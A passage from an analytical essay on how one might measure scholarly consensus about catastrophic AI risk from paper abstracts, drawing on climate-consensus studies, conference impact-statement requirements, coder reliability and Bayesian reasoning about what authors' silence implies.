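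The next table shows how seven of these papers would be coded under each of the four candidate statements.

| Paper | Could cause a catastrophe | Probability at least 1% | Likely without countermeasures | Should be a global priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Zou and colleagues | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Burns and colleagues | silent, or implied endorsement | silent | silent, or implied endorsement | silent |
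| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | endorses | silent | silent | endorses |
| Müller and Cannon | silent, or implied endorsement | silent | implied rejection | silent |
| Silva and Oduro | silent | silent | silent | implied rejection |
| Swoboda and colleagues | silent | silent | silent | silent |

Seven hand-picked papers cannot measure how common a position is in the literature. If the doubtful cases count as silent, the endorsement rate among papers with a position is 100% for the first statement, 0% for the third and 50% for the fourth. The second statement has no rate because no paper takes a position on it. A language model could code each abstract against all four statements at little extra cost, and publishing all four results would make a study much harder to misread than publishing only one.

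### When a paper endorses by implication

Most of the doubtful cases involve implicit endorsement, the code for papers that never state the claim but seem to assume it. Two reviews of climate research illustrate how much this code matters. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes analysed 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 that matched "global climate change", and counted 75% as endorsing the consensus. Cook and colleagues later rated 894 papers that matched the same phrase in the same years, and counted 28% as endorsing it.

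The two studies coded nearly the same papers by different rules. Oreskes assumed that papers on mitigation and on the impacts of climate change implicitly accept that humans cause it. Cook and colleagues wanted some sign of this in the abstract. Their caution makes most sense for impact papers, because a biologist can show that a changing climate affects marine predators without taking a view on why the climate is changing.

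For the famous result, the disagreement hardly matters. Neither study found a single paper in this set that rejected the consensus, so among papers with a position the rate is 100% under both rules. The full climate sample is almost as stable. Without the implicit codes on either side, it contains 986 explicit endorsements and 24 explicit rejections:

986 / (986 + 24) = 97.6%

Three quarters of the endorsements in the climate study were implicit, but the consensus would have been there without them. Counting only abstracts that explicitly endorsed or rejected human-caused warming, adding the 40 that call the cause uncertain lowers the share of endorsements to 93.9%.

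In AI, the same coding rule could create a consensus. Suppose, for illustration, that coders found 50 explicit endorsements and 50 explicit rejections, an endorsement rate of 50%. If they then decided that alignment research presupposes a catastrophic risk, they would add as endorsements the 398 conference papers on alignment training that Silva and Oduro identified. The rate would rise to 448 out of 498, or 90%, even though the coders had found no more papers that mention catastrophe.

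### Whether safety work implies belief in catastrophe

That decision would be defensible if people did alignment research only because they feared a catastrophe. The best evidence on this comes from two reviews of what safety papers are about. *AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, covers only papers whose stated motivation includes a clear need for safe AI. Even so, the 383 papers in the review deal mostly with ordinary engineering problems.

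The review sorts the papers into eight types of risk. The few that directly discuss existential risk belong to the smallest type, "undesirable behavior", along with theoretical work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction. Research on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals is in a larger group, but one influential paper there is about training language models with human feedback to follow instructions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also report that early work on safer training for simulated agents mainly addressed technical and computational problems, and that only more recent studies explicitly aimed to match the agents' goals to human ones.

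Their search favoured this result. It used the stems "safe", "robust" and "align", which bring in many papers on noisy data, and it ended in November 2023, before most of the growth in safety research at the big conferences. It also left out the forums where people argue about catastrophe most openly.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later study by the same two researchers, corrects for some of this. It compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers on AI ethics. The safety set combines the original 383 papers with 1,397 more from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. If working on safety implies belief in catastrophe in any set of papers, it should in this one.

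One of the researchers read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it addresses. The most common safety label, with 282 papers, was for poor choices in how to model a problem. Another 154 papers concerned robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. The labels closest to the catastrophe debate were less common:

- 120 papers on instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which would help an AI system achieve almost any other goal;
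- 40 on cyberattacks;
- 37 on systems that improve themselves repeatedly;
- 34 on agents that resist being shut down;
- 21 on the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

None of these groups makes up more than 7% of the safety papers. The groups can overlap, so adding them up could count some papers more than once.

The labels record the type of risk, not how bad the authors think it is. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that words for catastrophic risk appear in the safety papers and hardly ever in the ethics papers, so at least some safety researchers mention catastrophic risk in their titles or abstracts.

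It is therefore unsafe to infer a belief in catastrophe from a paper's topic. A stricter rule would allow level 3 only where the abstract names a catastrophic harm, or something that plainly amounts to one, as a problem the work should help prevent. Many worried researchers would then be counted as silent. The climate study had the same problem. Researchers rated their own work for 71 of the papers that Oreskes and Cook had both covered, and they rated 69% of those papers as endorsements, close to Oreskes's 75%. The generous rule was closer to the truth in climate science, but only the researchers who wrote the AI papers could settle whether it would be in AI.

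### How often coders disagree

Written rules still leave room for judgement. In the climate study, two raters coded each abstract, and they initially disagreed on 33% of the endorsement ratings. After comparing notes, they still disagreed on 16%.

Tol argued that the remaining errors could have inflated the consensus, and that the correct figure was 91%. He estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were wrong and assumed that mistakes followed the same pattern at every level of the scale. This turned almost 300 abstracts coded "no position" into rejections, though Cook and colleagues note that Tol did not identify any of them. They found that when raters changed a "no position" code, 98% of the changes were to endorsement and 2% to rejection. Correcting for errors in that pattern gives a consensus of 97.2%.

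The climate result could absorb such errors because thousands of abstracts took a position. An AI sample would be much more fragile. Imagine 10,000 AI abstracts of which 60 endorse the target statement, 40 reject it and 9,900 are silent. The true rate among papers with a position is 60%. If coders mistake just 1% of the silent papers for implicit endorsements, they add 99, and the rate becomes:

(60 + 99) / (60 + 99 + 40) = 80%

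The same 1% error in the climate study would have added 79 endorsements and left the result at 97.1%.

Wrongly coding papers as rejections can distort the result even in climate science. Cook and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier study by Schulte, which covered 539 "global climate change" abstracts from 2004 to early 2007. Schulte counted 45% as endorsing and 6% as rejecting, or 88% endorsement among those with a position. For roughly the same papers, Cook's raters found 97% endorsement and none of the six explicit rejections that Schulte had reported.

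Language models are more consistent than people in some respects, but they have the same trouble with questions of purpose. When Silva and Oduro compared their labels with a second model's, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether an abstract was about safety or ethics at all. They agreed 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to stay in the study. This second figure sounds respectable until one allows for luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two coders, does this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

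kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the papers passed the test, so two coders who guessed at the same rates as these models would have agreed about 72% of the time:

(0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates. Silva and Oduro also report Gwet's AC1, which is designed for that situation and comes to 0.79. A human reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. The kappa of 0.46 therefore probably understates the coding's reliability. It also covers safety and ethics papers together, and agreement on safety papers alone might be higher or lower.

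In a study of catastrophic risk, the imbalance would be far worse. If two coders each marked a random 99% of abstracts as silent, they would agree 98% of the time without reading them. Raw agreement could therefore look excellent even if the coders had no skill at finding endorsements. The researchers would need to check agreement on the papers that at least one coder had marked as taking a position.

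In Silva and Oduro's study, the models did best when they could rely on explicit wording and worst when they had to judge what mattered to the authors. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentions harm to people or social groups, compared with 0.46 for how central the paper's concern is. This is another reason to define implicit endorsement narrowly, and it fits the 2026 conference classification team's decision not to score papers for their relevance to existential risk.

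Longer and more argumentative texts are not necessarily easier to code. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) sorted 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers by whether their core argument concerned short-term risk (31), long-term risk (11) or no risk (32). They briefly tried a language model and judged its risk classification unreliable, but models have improved greatly since then, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The reliability of the human coding is also unclear, because the three coders divided the articles among themselves and the study gives no measure of their agreement.

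### Coders with views of their own

Cook's raters accepted the consensus they were measuring and volunteered for a website that defends it. Cook and colleagues acknowledged that this might have made the raters too quick to see endorsement. *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) adds that the study did not test for systematic differences between raters or explain how it kept them independent. The best answer to the concern about bias is that the papers' authors rated their own work as endorsing the consensus more often than the volunteers had. Any bias therefore seems to have made the volunteers too cautious.

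Replacing the volunteers with a language model would not remove the problem, because models also have positions on AI risk, or at least give consistent answers when asked. Kauk asked 241 models the survey question on extinction and disempowerment, and their median answer was 10%, twice the median among AI researchers. When the models were asked for the most likely cause, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI and almost none were malicious use.

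Kauk did not ask the models to code papers, and a model that states a 10% risk may still apply written rules fairly. But the answers suggest an error to look for. A model that associates catastrophe mainly with rogue AI might code a vague sentence about superhuman systems as an endorsement and miss the endorsement in a plain warning about engineered pathogens. Researchers could test for this error by giving the model invented abstracts that state the same level of danger from different causes.

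A study with human coders can guard against bias by pairing someone who fears an AI catastrophe with someone who finds the idea absurd, then checking where their codes differ. Such a pair would be harder to find among language models. In Kauk's study, the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers gave answers between 0% and 70%. Two models may therefore agree because they share the same bias.

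## What capabilities papers say about harm

Even by the 2026 figures, safety papers make up less than 10% of papers at the largest machine learning conferences. Anyone who codes AI abstracts will therefore mostly read about work that makes systems faster, cheaper or more accurate. The endorsement rate among all papers will depend heavily on how often that work mentions catastrophe.

The studies closest to this question count mentions of any kind of harm, from a biased hiring tool to a stolen password. A paper that names a harm may not be warning of a catastrophe, so these counts set only an upper limit on how many papers warn of one.

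### Influential papers before 2020

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Ninety-eight contained no reference to potential negative impacts, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it.

The coding looks reliable. Two coders rated each paper in a 40% subset, and their agreement on negative impacts was 0.79 on a version of kappa for ordered categories. No paper earned the top mark for discussing harm, even though the standard was generous. A discussion only had to be as detailed as a typical discussion of technical implications, whether or not it convinced the coders.

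Thirty-two of these papers mentioned a social need that the work might serve, although only four made the connection rigorously. Papers that mentioned a social need outnumbered those that mentioned a possible harm by 16 to 1.

The papers predate both ChatGPT and the first NeurIPS rule requiring authors to write about the effects of their work. They are also not a random sample, because Birhane and colleagues chose papers for their influence on the field. Even in a random sample, two such papers out of 100 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7%.

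### The year NeurIPS required an answer

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering its good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that a discussion of broader impact did not apply to them.

The nearest thing to an experiment on capabilities papers' silence about harm was the NeurIPS 2020 requirement that papers include a broader impact statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements and classed 185 of them, about 10%, as effectively opting out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest was "Not applicable".

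Most authors wrote about harm, or at least used its vocabulary. Synonyms of "negative" appeared in 80% of the statements and synonyms of "positive" in 90%. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, and it is, since a word like "bad" may refer to a bad estimate. Still, 80% is far more than the two papers out of 100.

The statements were mostly about familiar problems. The most common words connected with society included "privacy", "bias", "fairness", "robustness" and "safety". The published list has only 30 words, and the last, "safety", occurs 202 times. "Catastrophic" could have appeared in 100 statements without making the list, so the word counts don't prove that nobody raised the subject.

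A closer reading gets further. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the same statements in random order and grouped their contents into themes:

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
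| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Fake or misleading media | 6% |

They report no theme for human extinction, loss of control or highly advanced AI. One statement did warn that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses, but only in its last two sentences.

The missing theme is better evidence than the word list, but it doesn't mean that no statement raised the concern. The researchers built their themes from what recurred, and they stopped at 300 statements because more were adding little. A concern that came up in two or three statements could easily have been grouped under misuse or safety, or left out of the themes.

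A coder looking for a probability of catastrophe this century would also have found almost nothing useful in the statements. Only 31 of the 300 indicated when the consequences might arrive, and those were rarely more specific than "immediate" or "long run".

The statements are also unlikely to be carefully considered opinions. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on theirs, and nearly half had spent less than one. Most of the research was presumably finished before they wrote them. Someone who has an hour to write a compulsory section will tend to mention the same harms as everyone else.

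### What happened when the statement became optional

NeurIPS dropped the requirement for an impact statement after a year. In 2021 it encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts and gave them a checklist, but a paper could be accepted without a statement. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, although authors got an extra page for this and other new requirements.

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, found impact statements in 768 papers, 32.9% of the total. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", which could miss a discussion in other words, but they also read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion the search had missed.

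The share of papers with a real statement fell from about 90% to 33% in one year at the same conference. Researchers' opinions about AI are very unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the figures reflect the conference's rules more than researchers' worries.

The team coded a random sample of 231 of the 768 statements. Thirty-three, or 14%, described malicious users, most often people who make fake videos or spy on others. Another 18 ruled out social harm on the grounds that the work was theoretical. Although NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative impacts, 84 statements discussed positive ones, and some discussed only those.

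The study has no category for catastrophe, but two of its examples come close to describing one. In one statement, the authors warned that their work could help someone develop biochemical weapons. In another, they discussed the risk that an AI system would not match human values, and proposed training on human preferences as a remedy. Liu and colleagues note that the harms authors repeatedly mention vary widely in severity, and their short list includes both biochemical weapons and fake news.

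Suppose these were the only two statements of their kind in the sample. They would make up 0.9% of the statements and, because two thirds of papers had no statement, about 0.3% of all papers:

2 / 231 × 0.329 ≈ 0.003

These two examples are not a full count, so the true number may be higher. It is doubtful that both would pass a strict coding rule, because a biochemical weapon might kill a dozen people or millions, and a mismatch with human values might only make a chatbot rude.

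### The rules since then

NeurIPS still uses a checklist, and the version reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) includes a question on whether a submission discusses both positive and negative impacts. Authors may answer that it does not, or that the work has no societal impact, as long as they explain why. According to the guidelines, the conference expects many papers to be foundational and "not tied to particular applications, let alone deployments", and authors should point out a harmful use only if there is a direct path to it.

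A capabilities paper can nearly always leave out catastrophe if it has to discuss only the harms to which it has a direct path. For example, a method that trains language models with half the computing power might bring dangerous systems closer, but only after other people have adopted it, built a much stronger model and released that model without adequate safeguards. Few authors would call this a direct path. The method's effect on a hospital's running costs is easier to trace and far more pleasant to write about.

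The guidelines also give examples of negative impacts: disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, and privacy and security problems. None of these is a catastrophe, so an author who uses the list as a prompt will think of harms like deepfakes rather than pandemics.

Individual answers show how little the checklist can demand:

- *Statistical Guarantees for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical paper on a standard training method, anticipates no direct negative impacts because it proposes no system that anyone could deploy.
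- *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) has no discussion of societal impact and describes any such impact as indirect.
- *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) has the answer that the work has no societal impact, which is surprising for a paper on extreme events.

These three examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how common such answers are. When authors write that their theorem will harm nobody, they are describing only the theorem. The paper therefore belongs at 4a, no position, on the seven-level scale, though a coder could easily mistake the statement for a denial that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

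ICML makes it even easier to avoid discussing harm, because its recent paper template includes an impact statement that authors may paste in unchanged. Authors who use it state that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers encourage authors to consider whether their paper needs more than this. But a coder who finds the sentence in 1,000 papers learns very little about those research teams' views on harm.

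Other conferences have softer or stricter rules. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss ethical and social consequences. ACL and EMNLP, the big conferences on language processing, require authors to include a section on limitations and fill in a checklist with a question about potential risks.

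EMNLP published the Responsible NLP checklists for its 3,214 accepted papers in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) found that 53% of authors dismissed potential risks or social impacts. Authors are supposed to explain each "no" answer, but 44.9% of the explanations were poor, often very brief or empty. This is the most recent of the large counts, and it suggests that about half the field still doesn't give an answer when asked about risk.

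*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises NeurIPS for burying the question of impact in a long checklist that does not reach a paper's readers. Someone who codes abstracts would therefore miss even a thoughtful answer in the checklist.

### Recent papers on language processing

The largest recent study of what authors admit about their own work covers limitations rather than impacts. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code the Limitations sections of 16,067 ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025. The most common limitation by far, found in 63% of papers, was the scope of the study, such as testing only small models or only English.

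Harm to people or the planet was rare:

| Limitation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and unfairness | 453 | 2.8% |
| Potential for misuse | 246 | 1.5% |
| Societal and ethical risks | 228 | 1.4% |
| Privacy and security | 192 | 1.2% |
| Toxic output | 128 | 0.8% |
| Environmental impact | 106 | 0.7% |

These rows cover at most 1,353 papers, or 8.4%, since some papers may appear in more than one row. The total includes safety and ethics papers, so the share among capabilities papers is probably lower.

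None of the study's 40 codes for limitations concerns catastrophe. The model could propose new codes as it went along, and the researchers kept one that applied to only three papers, so a recurring worry about catastrophe could have had its own code. But when the researchers tested the model on themes outside its list, it labelled 61% of them as new and put another 35% under an existing code. Some of the 246 papers coded under misuse might therefore warn about engineered pathogens.

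These shares are low partly because a Limitations section is for weaknesses of the research, and many authors would discuss social harm in a separate ethics statement, which the study did not cover. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) extracted 1,580 such statements from about 8,000 papers from 2022 and 2023, so only about a fifth of the papers yielded one. More than a third of the statements raised no ethical concern. The most frequent concerns in the rest were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental damage.

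The same team asked 200 people, including some professionals in the field, to list their worries about language technology. Some ordinary users raised existential risk. One asked what would happen if the systems became hostile to humanity, and another whether people might one day be unable to shut them down. The professionals mostly named concerns that the papers already contained. The survey was small and recruited people through social media and mailing lists, so it is weak evidence of how the two groups differ. It does show that members of the public, when asked an open question, can raise fears that are not among the common concerns in research papers.

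Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested whether language models could extract the concerns automatically. The models often missed negation. Given a statement whose authors foresaw no significant harm, one model listed "significant harm" as a concern. These were small models from 2024, and current ones should do much better, but the mistake would be serious in a study of catastrophe because many capabilities papers contain a sentence that denies any harm. A coder that missed the denial would record those papers as warnings.

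Papers that deal directly with people may also rarely mention some harms. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) reviewed about 150 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction, all of which used language models, and found that three raised hate speech and one discussed environmental harm.

### Exceptions

Some capabilities papers discuss harm at length. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, had the longest broader impact statement at NeurIPS 2020, at 4,337 words. The paper covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of its authors had worked mainly on those questions. It also won one of the conference's best paper awards, so the long discussion evidently did not put off the judges.

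The abstract of the GPT-3 paper contains much less about harm. In it the authors report that people struggle to tell the model's news articles from human ones and say that they discuss broader societal impacts, but they name no specific harm. A coder who read only the abstract would code the paper as 4a, even though its discussion of impacts is one of the most thorough in the field.

Unlike the checklist answers above, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes its own impact as negligible but says that its research area, models that reuse their layers to think for longer, has clear potential negative impacts. It discusses those impacts in its appendices.

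The clearest exceptions are the safety frameworks and system cards of the companies that build the most powerful models. These documents contain warnings about the same systems that capabilities researchers are trying to improve, but a sample of conference abstracts will include only the improvements.

### Upper limits on mentions of catastrophe

None of the studies above counts how many capabilities abstracts mention catastrophic risk. Any figure for that has to be inferred from mentions of harm in general.

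If 2% of a set of papers mention any negative consequence, at most 2% mention a catastrophic one. This limit applies only to the papers and passages that the coders examined.

| Papers | Text examined | Highest possible share that mention catastrophe there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highly cited papers, 2008 to 2019 (Birhane and colleagues) | Abstract, introduction, discussion, conclusion | 2% |
| NeurIPS 2020 (Ashurst and colleagues) | Required impact statement | 90% |
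| NeurIPS 2021 (Liu and colleagues) | Optional impact statement | 33% |
| ACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2025 (Thaeprasit and colleagues) | Limitations section | 8% |

The 90% limit is nearly useless, and the themes of the statements suggest that the real figure was a tiny fraction of it. The 2% limit is the one that matters for abstract coding, because only it covers abstracts and nobody had asked those authors to write about harm. But it may leave out some relevant papers, because the coders were looking for negative effects of the research itself. If a paper presented dangerous AI as a problem for its method to solve, they might have coded it as serving a social need instead. This should be rare among capabilities papers, which by definition have no safety aim, though it could happen in a sentence of background.

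I also can't assume that the limit still holds in 2026. People discuss catastrophic risk in public far more than they did in 2019, and a sentence about it no longer looks eccentric in the introduction to a paper on language models. However, an abstract has room for only a few sentences, and authors need them for the method and results. I haven't measured the current share, but I expect that well below 2% of capabilities abstracts mention catastrophe even now.

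Even if very few capabilities papers mention catastrophic risk, they could supply a good part of the positions that coders find, because there are so many capabilities papers. A random sample of 12,000 papers from Silva and Oduro's conferences would include about 11,600 that are not about safety. If 0.3% of those mentioned a catastrophic risk, the rate that the two examples from 2021 would give, coders would find about 35 such papers. The same sample would contain only about five safety papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control or biorisk.

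## What a paper's silence says about its authors' views

Most AI papers, and nearly all capabilities papers, would give coders no position on catastrophic risk to record. An endorsement rate can leave these papers out, but that doesn't explain why their authors wrote nothing on the subject. There are at least five possible explanations:

- Everyone accepts the claim, so the authors saw no need to state it.
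- The claim has no bearing on the paper.
- The authors reject the claim and don't think it worth discussing.
- The authors have no view.
- The authors have a view, but the conventions of research papers discourage them from giving it.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same paper. Climate researchers relied mainly on the first and found a way to test it.

### The climate defence of silence

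Oreskes holds that scientists write about questions that are still open and leave out what they all agree on. Cook (2013), in *The Consensus Project self-rating data now available*, adds that abstracts have little room for settled facts. He points out that few geographers use an abstract to mention that the Earth is round. If this is right, the share of abstracts that take no position should rise as a question is settled. Among climate abstracts, that share rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year between 1991 and 2011, but this could also be because a growing field branches out into topics that have little to do with the cause of warming.

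Authors' ratings of their own papers are better evidence of their views. Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their whole papers on the scale the volunteers had used for the abstracts, and received ratings for 2,142 papers. The volunteers had found no clear position in 1,339 of the abstracts. The authors rated 53.8% of those papers as endorsing human-caused warming.

A reader's tabulation of the data, posted under Cook's article, shows what happened to the rest. The authors rated 597 of the papers as taking no position even in the full text, and only 20 as rejecting human-caused warming. So where a silent abstract belonged to a paper with a position, that position was almost always endorsement:

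720 / (720 + 20) ≈ 97%

This is the same rate as among the abstracts that took a position, which strongly supports the view that the researchers whose abstracts took no position did not include a large group of sceptics.

Only 14% of the authors the team emailed replied, and they may have differed from the rest. The respondents' abstracts looked fairly typical, though. The volunteers had coded 36.9% of them as endorsements and 0.6% as rejections, compared with 32.6% and 0.7% in the full sample.

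The other weakness matters more for AI. Cook and colleagues told authors to rate what their paper said, not their personal opinion. The ratings therefore show that many papers endorsed the claim outside the abstract, but they don't show what the other 597 papers' authors believed. Learning that requires the separate surveys of climate experts.

The geochemist James Powell thinks that Cook and colleagues should have gone further and counted silence as acceptance. He argues that scientists seldom endorse the prevailing theory of their field explicitly, while anyone with evidence against it is very likely to publish it. To show this, he looked at fields where the consensus is not in doubt. None of 261 abstracts from a journal of evolutionary biology explicitly endorsed or rejected Darwinian evolution, and he found the same pattern in 500 articles on plate tectonics. An endorsement rate among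 papers that take a position can't be calculated for either sample, because no papers took one.

Powell therefore counts only rejections and treats every other paper as accepting the consensus. He combined five reviews covering 54,195 climate articles and found 31 that rejected human-caused warming, which puts the consensus at 99.94% by his method. Roy Spencer, a climate scientist who disputes the consensus, is an awkward case for this method. The volunteers coded one of his papers as a rejection and five others as silent, so Powell's rule would count those five as acceptances. Powell replies that there can't be many scientists like Spencer.

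One of Powell's examples supports a different explanation, that silence often reflects a paper's topic. James Hansen, one of the best-known scientists to warn of global warming, had 16 papers in the sample coded as endorsements and six as silent. One of those six was about the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, a natural event that gave him no reason to discuss human emissions.

### Why the defence does not carry over to AI

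A climate paper that states no position may still assume that carbon emissions cause warming. A plan to limit warming by storing carbon in soil, for example, would be pointless if emissions did not cause it. This is why so many climate papers were rated as endorsements when their authors were asked about the full text. Most AI capabilities papers make no such assumption about catastrophe, because a faster way to train AI systems would work just as well whether a catastrophe were impossible or certain. If AI researchers rated their own papers in the same way, a researcher who feared catastrophe could truthfully answer that a paper on faster training takes no position. A useful version of the test would also have to ask researchers for their own views.

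Powell's rule fares even worse. Take the earlier imaginary sample, in which 60 of 10,000 abstracts endorse the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk, 40 reject it and the rest are silent. If silence counts as acceptance, 99.6% of the papers accept the claim:

(10,000 − 40) / 10,000 = 99.6%

If we test the opposite claim, that AI poses no catastrophic risk, the 60 papers that endorsed the first claim count as rejections, and the rule gives a consensus of 99.4%. The same papers would therefore show near-unanimity for both claims.

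The rule has this flaw in climate science too. If coders tested the claim that humans are *not* causing warming, the 3,896 endorsing abstracts would count as rejections and the other 67% of the sample as acceptance. Nobody would take that result seriously, because there is much other evidence about what climate scientists think. Powell relies on that evidence when he treats human-caused warming as the ruling theory. A coding study of AI papers could not start from a ruling theory in the same way, because its purpose would be to find out what researchers think about catastrophe.

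Reading AI papers' silence as agreement is most plausible for the weakest target statement, that AI *could* cause a catastrophe. Perhaps most researchers find this too obvious to mention, but agreement on so weak a claim would mean little. For stronger statements, the field's history doesn't support this reading. Climate scientists argued in their journals about the cause of warming before they moved on to other questions. But highly cited machine learning papers already contained almost no discussion of harm in 2008, long before the public dispute about catastrophe, so their silence can't have come from settling that dispute.

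### Silence as dismissal

Sceptics could draw the opposite conclusion, that silence shows researchers don't take catastrophic risk seriously. They could argue that researchers who believed their field might kill everyone would mention it or leave the field. The argument has some force, because it would be odd for people to believe this and write thousands of papers without hinting at it.

This argument fails for the same reason as the defence of silence. A paper on faster training gives a worried author no more occasion to discuss catastrophe than it gives a dismissive one. The argument also assumes that worried researchers believe their own work contributes to the danger. Readers debated this in the comments on *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023), an article on an earlier survey of the field. One reader argued that anyone with integrity who feared an extinction-level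 catastrophe would step back and reconsider. Others replied that most researchers don't think their particular work is dangerous, and that those who do may expect someone else to replace them if they leave. A researcher who accepted either reply could stay in the field and write a paper on image recognition without mentioning catastrophe.

### Researchers with no view

Many authors may never have formed an opinion about catastrophic risk. A researcher can have a successful career in machine learning without reading anything about loss of control. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

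This explanation is hard to test, because asking people for an opinion may cause them to form one. When researchers answer a survey question about extinction, some will report a view they have held for years and others will pick a number that seems reasonable. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doesn't think most respondents analyze the risk carefully. So "no position" may accurately describe many authors as well as their papers.

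### Researchers who keep quiet in papers

The remaining explanation is that some authors are worried but leave their worries out of their papers. Space is limited, reviewers want evidence, and a sentence about human extinction may look unscientific in a report on translation scores. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* similarly says that concerns about the most severe risks can be "difficult to voice", and offers the one-sentence statement as a way around this.

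People who build advanced AI do express such concerns outside research papers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who are both capabilities researchers by most definitions. But the statement names no catastrophe, so a strict coder might well record it as taking no position.

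Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes a more direct account of reticence from Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. This is the testimony of one person who had just resigned in protest, and it concerns interviews rather than papers. It makes reticence more believable but doesn't show how common it is. Dismissive authors may also keep quiet, because a sentence calling the danger nonsense would be just as out of place among the translation scores.

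### How much one silent paper should change an estimate

A small calculation shows how little silence reveals when hardly anyone speaks. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that 40% of authors are worried about an AI catastrophe. They mention the risk in 2% of their papers, and unworried authors mention it in 0.5% of theirs, perhaps to dismiss it. A coder picks a paper at random and finds no mention. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that its author is worried:

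P(worried | silent) = (0.40 × 0.98) / (0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.995)

= 0.392 / 0.989 ≈ 39.6%

After reading a paper that doesn't mention catastrophic risk, the coder lowers the probability that its authors are worried from 40% to 39.6%. The change is small because worried and unworried authors both rarely mention the risk, even though worried authors are four times as likely to do so.

A mention would be far more informative. It would raise the estimate from 40% to about 73%:

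(0.40 × 0.02) / (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.005) ≈ 73%

Silence would be stronger evidence that authors are unworried if worried authors usually mentioned the risk. If they mentioned it in 60% of their papers, a paper that didn't would lower the estimated chance that its authors are worried from 40% to about 21%. People who treat silence as dismissal seem to assume a rate like this.

A large sample would not solve the problem. With the original numbers, 1.1% of all papers would mention the risk, and a study of 70,000 abstracts could measure that rate very precisely. But the rate would also be 1.1% if only 10% of authors were worried and they mentioned the risk in 6.5% of their papers, or if 80% were worried and they mentioned it in 1.25%. To turn the rate of mentions into a share of worried authors, the coder would need to know how often worried and unworried authors each mention the risk. The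 coder can't learn that from abstracts, so somebody would have to ask the authors.

### What researchers answer when asked for a probability

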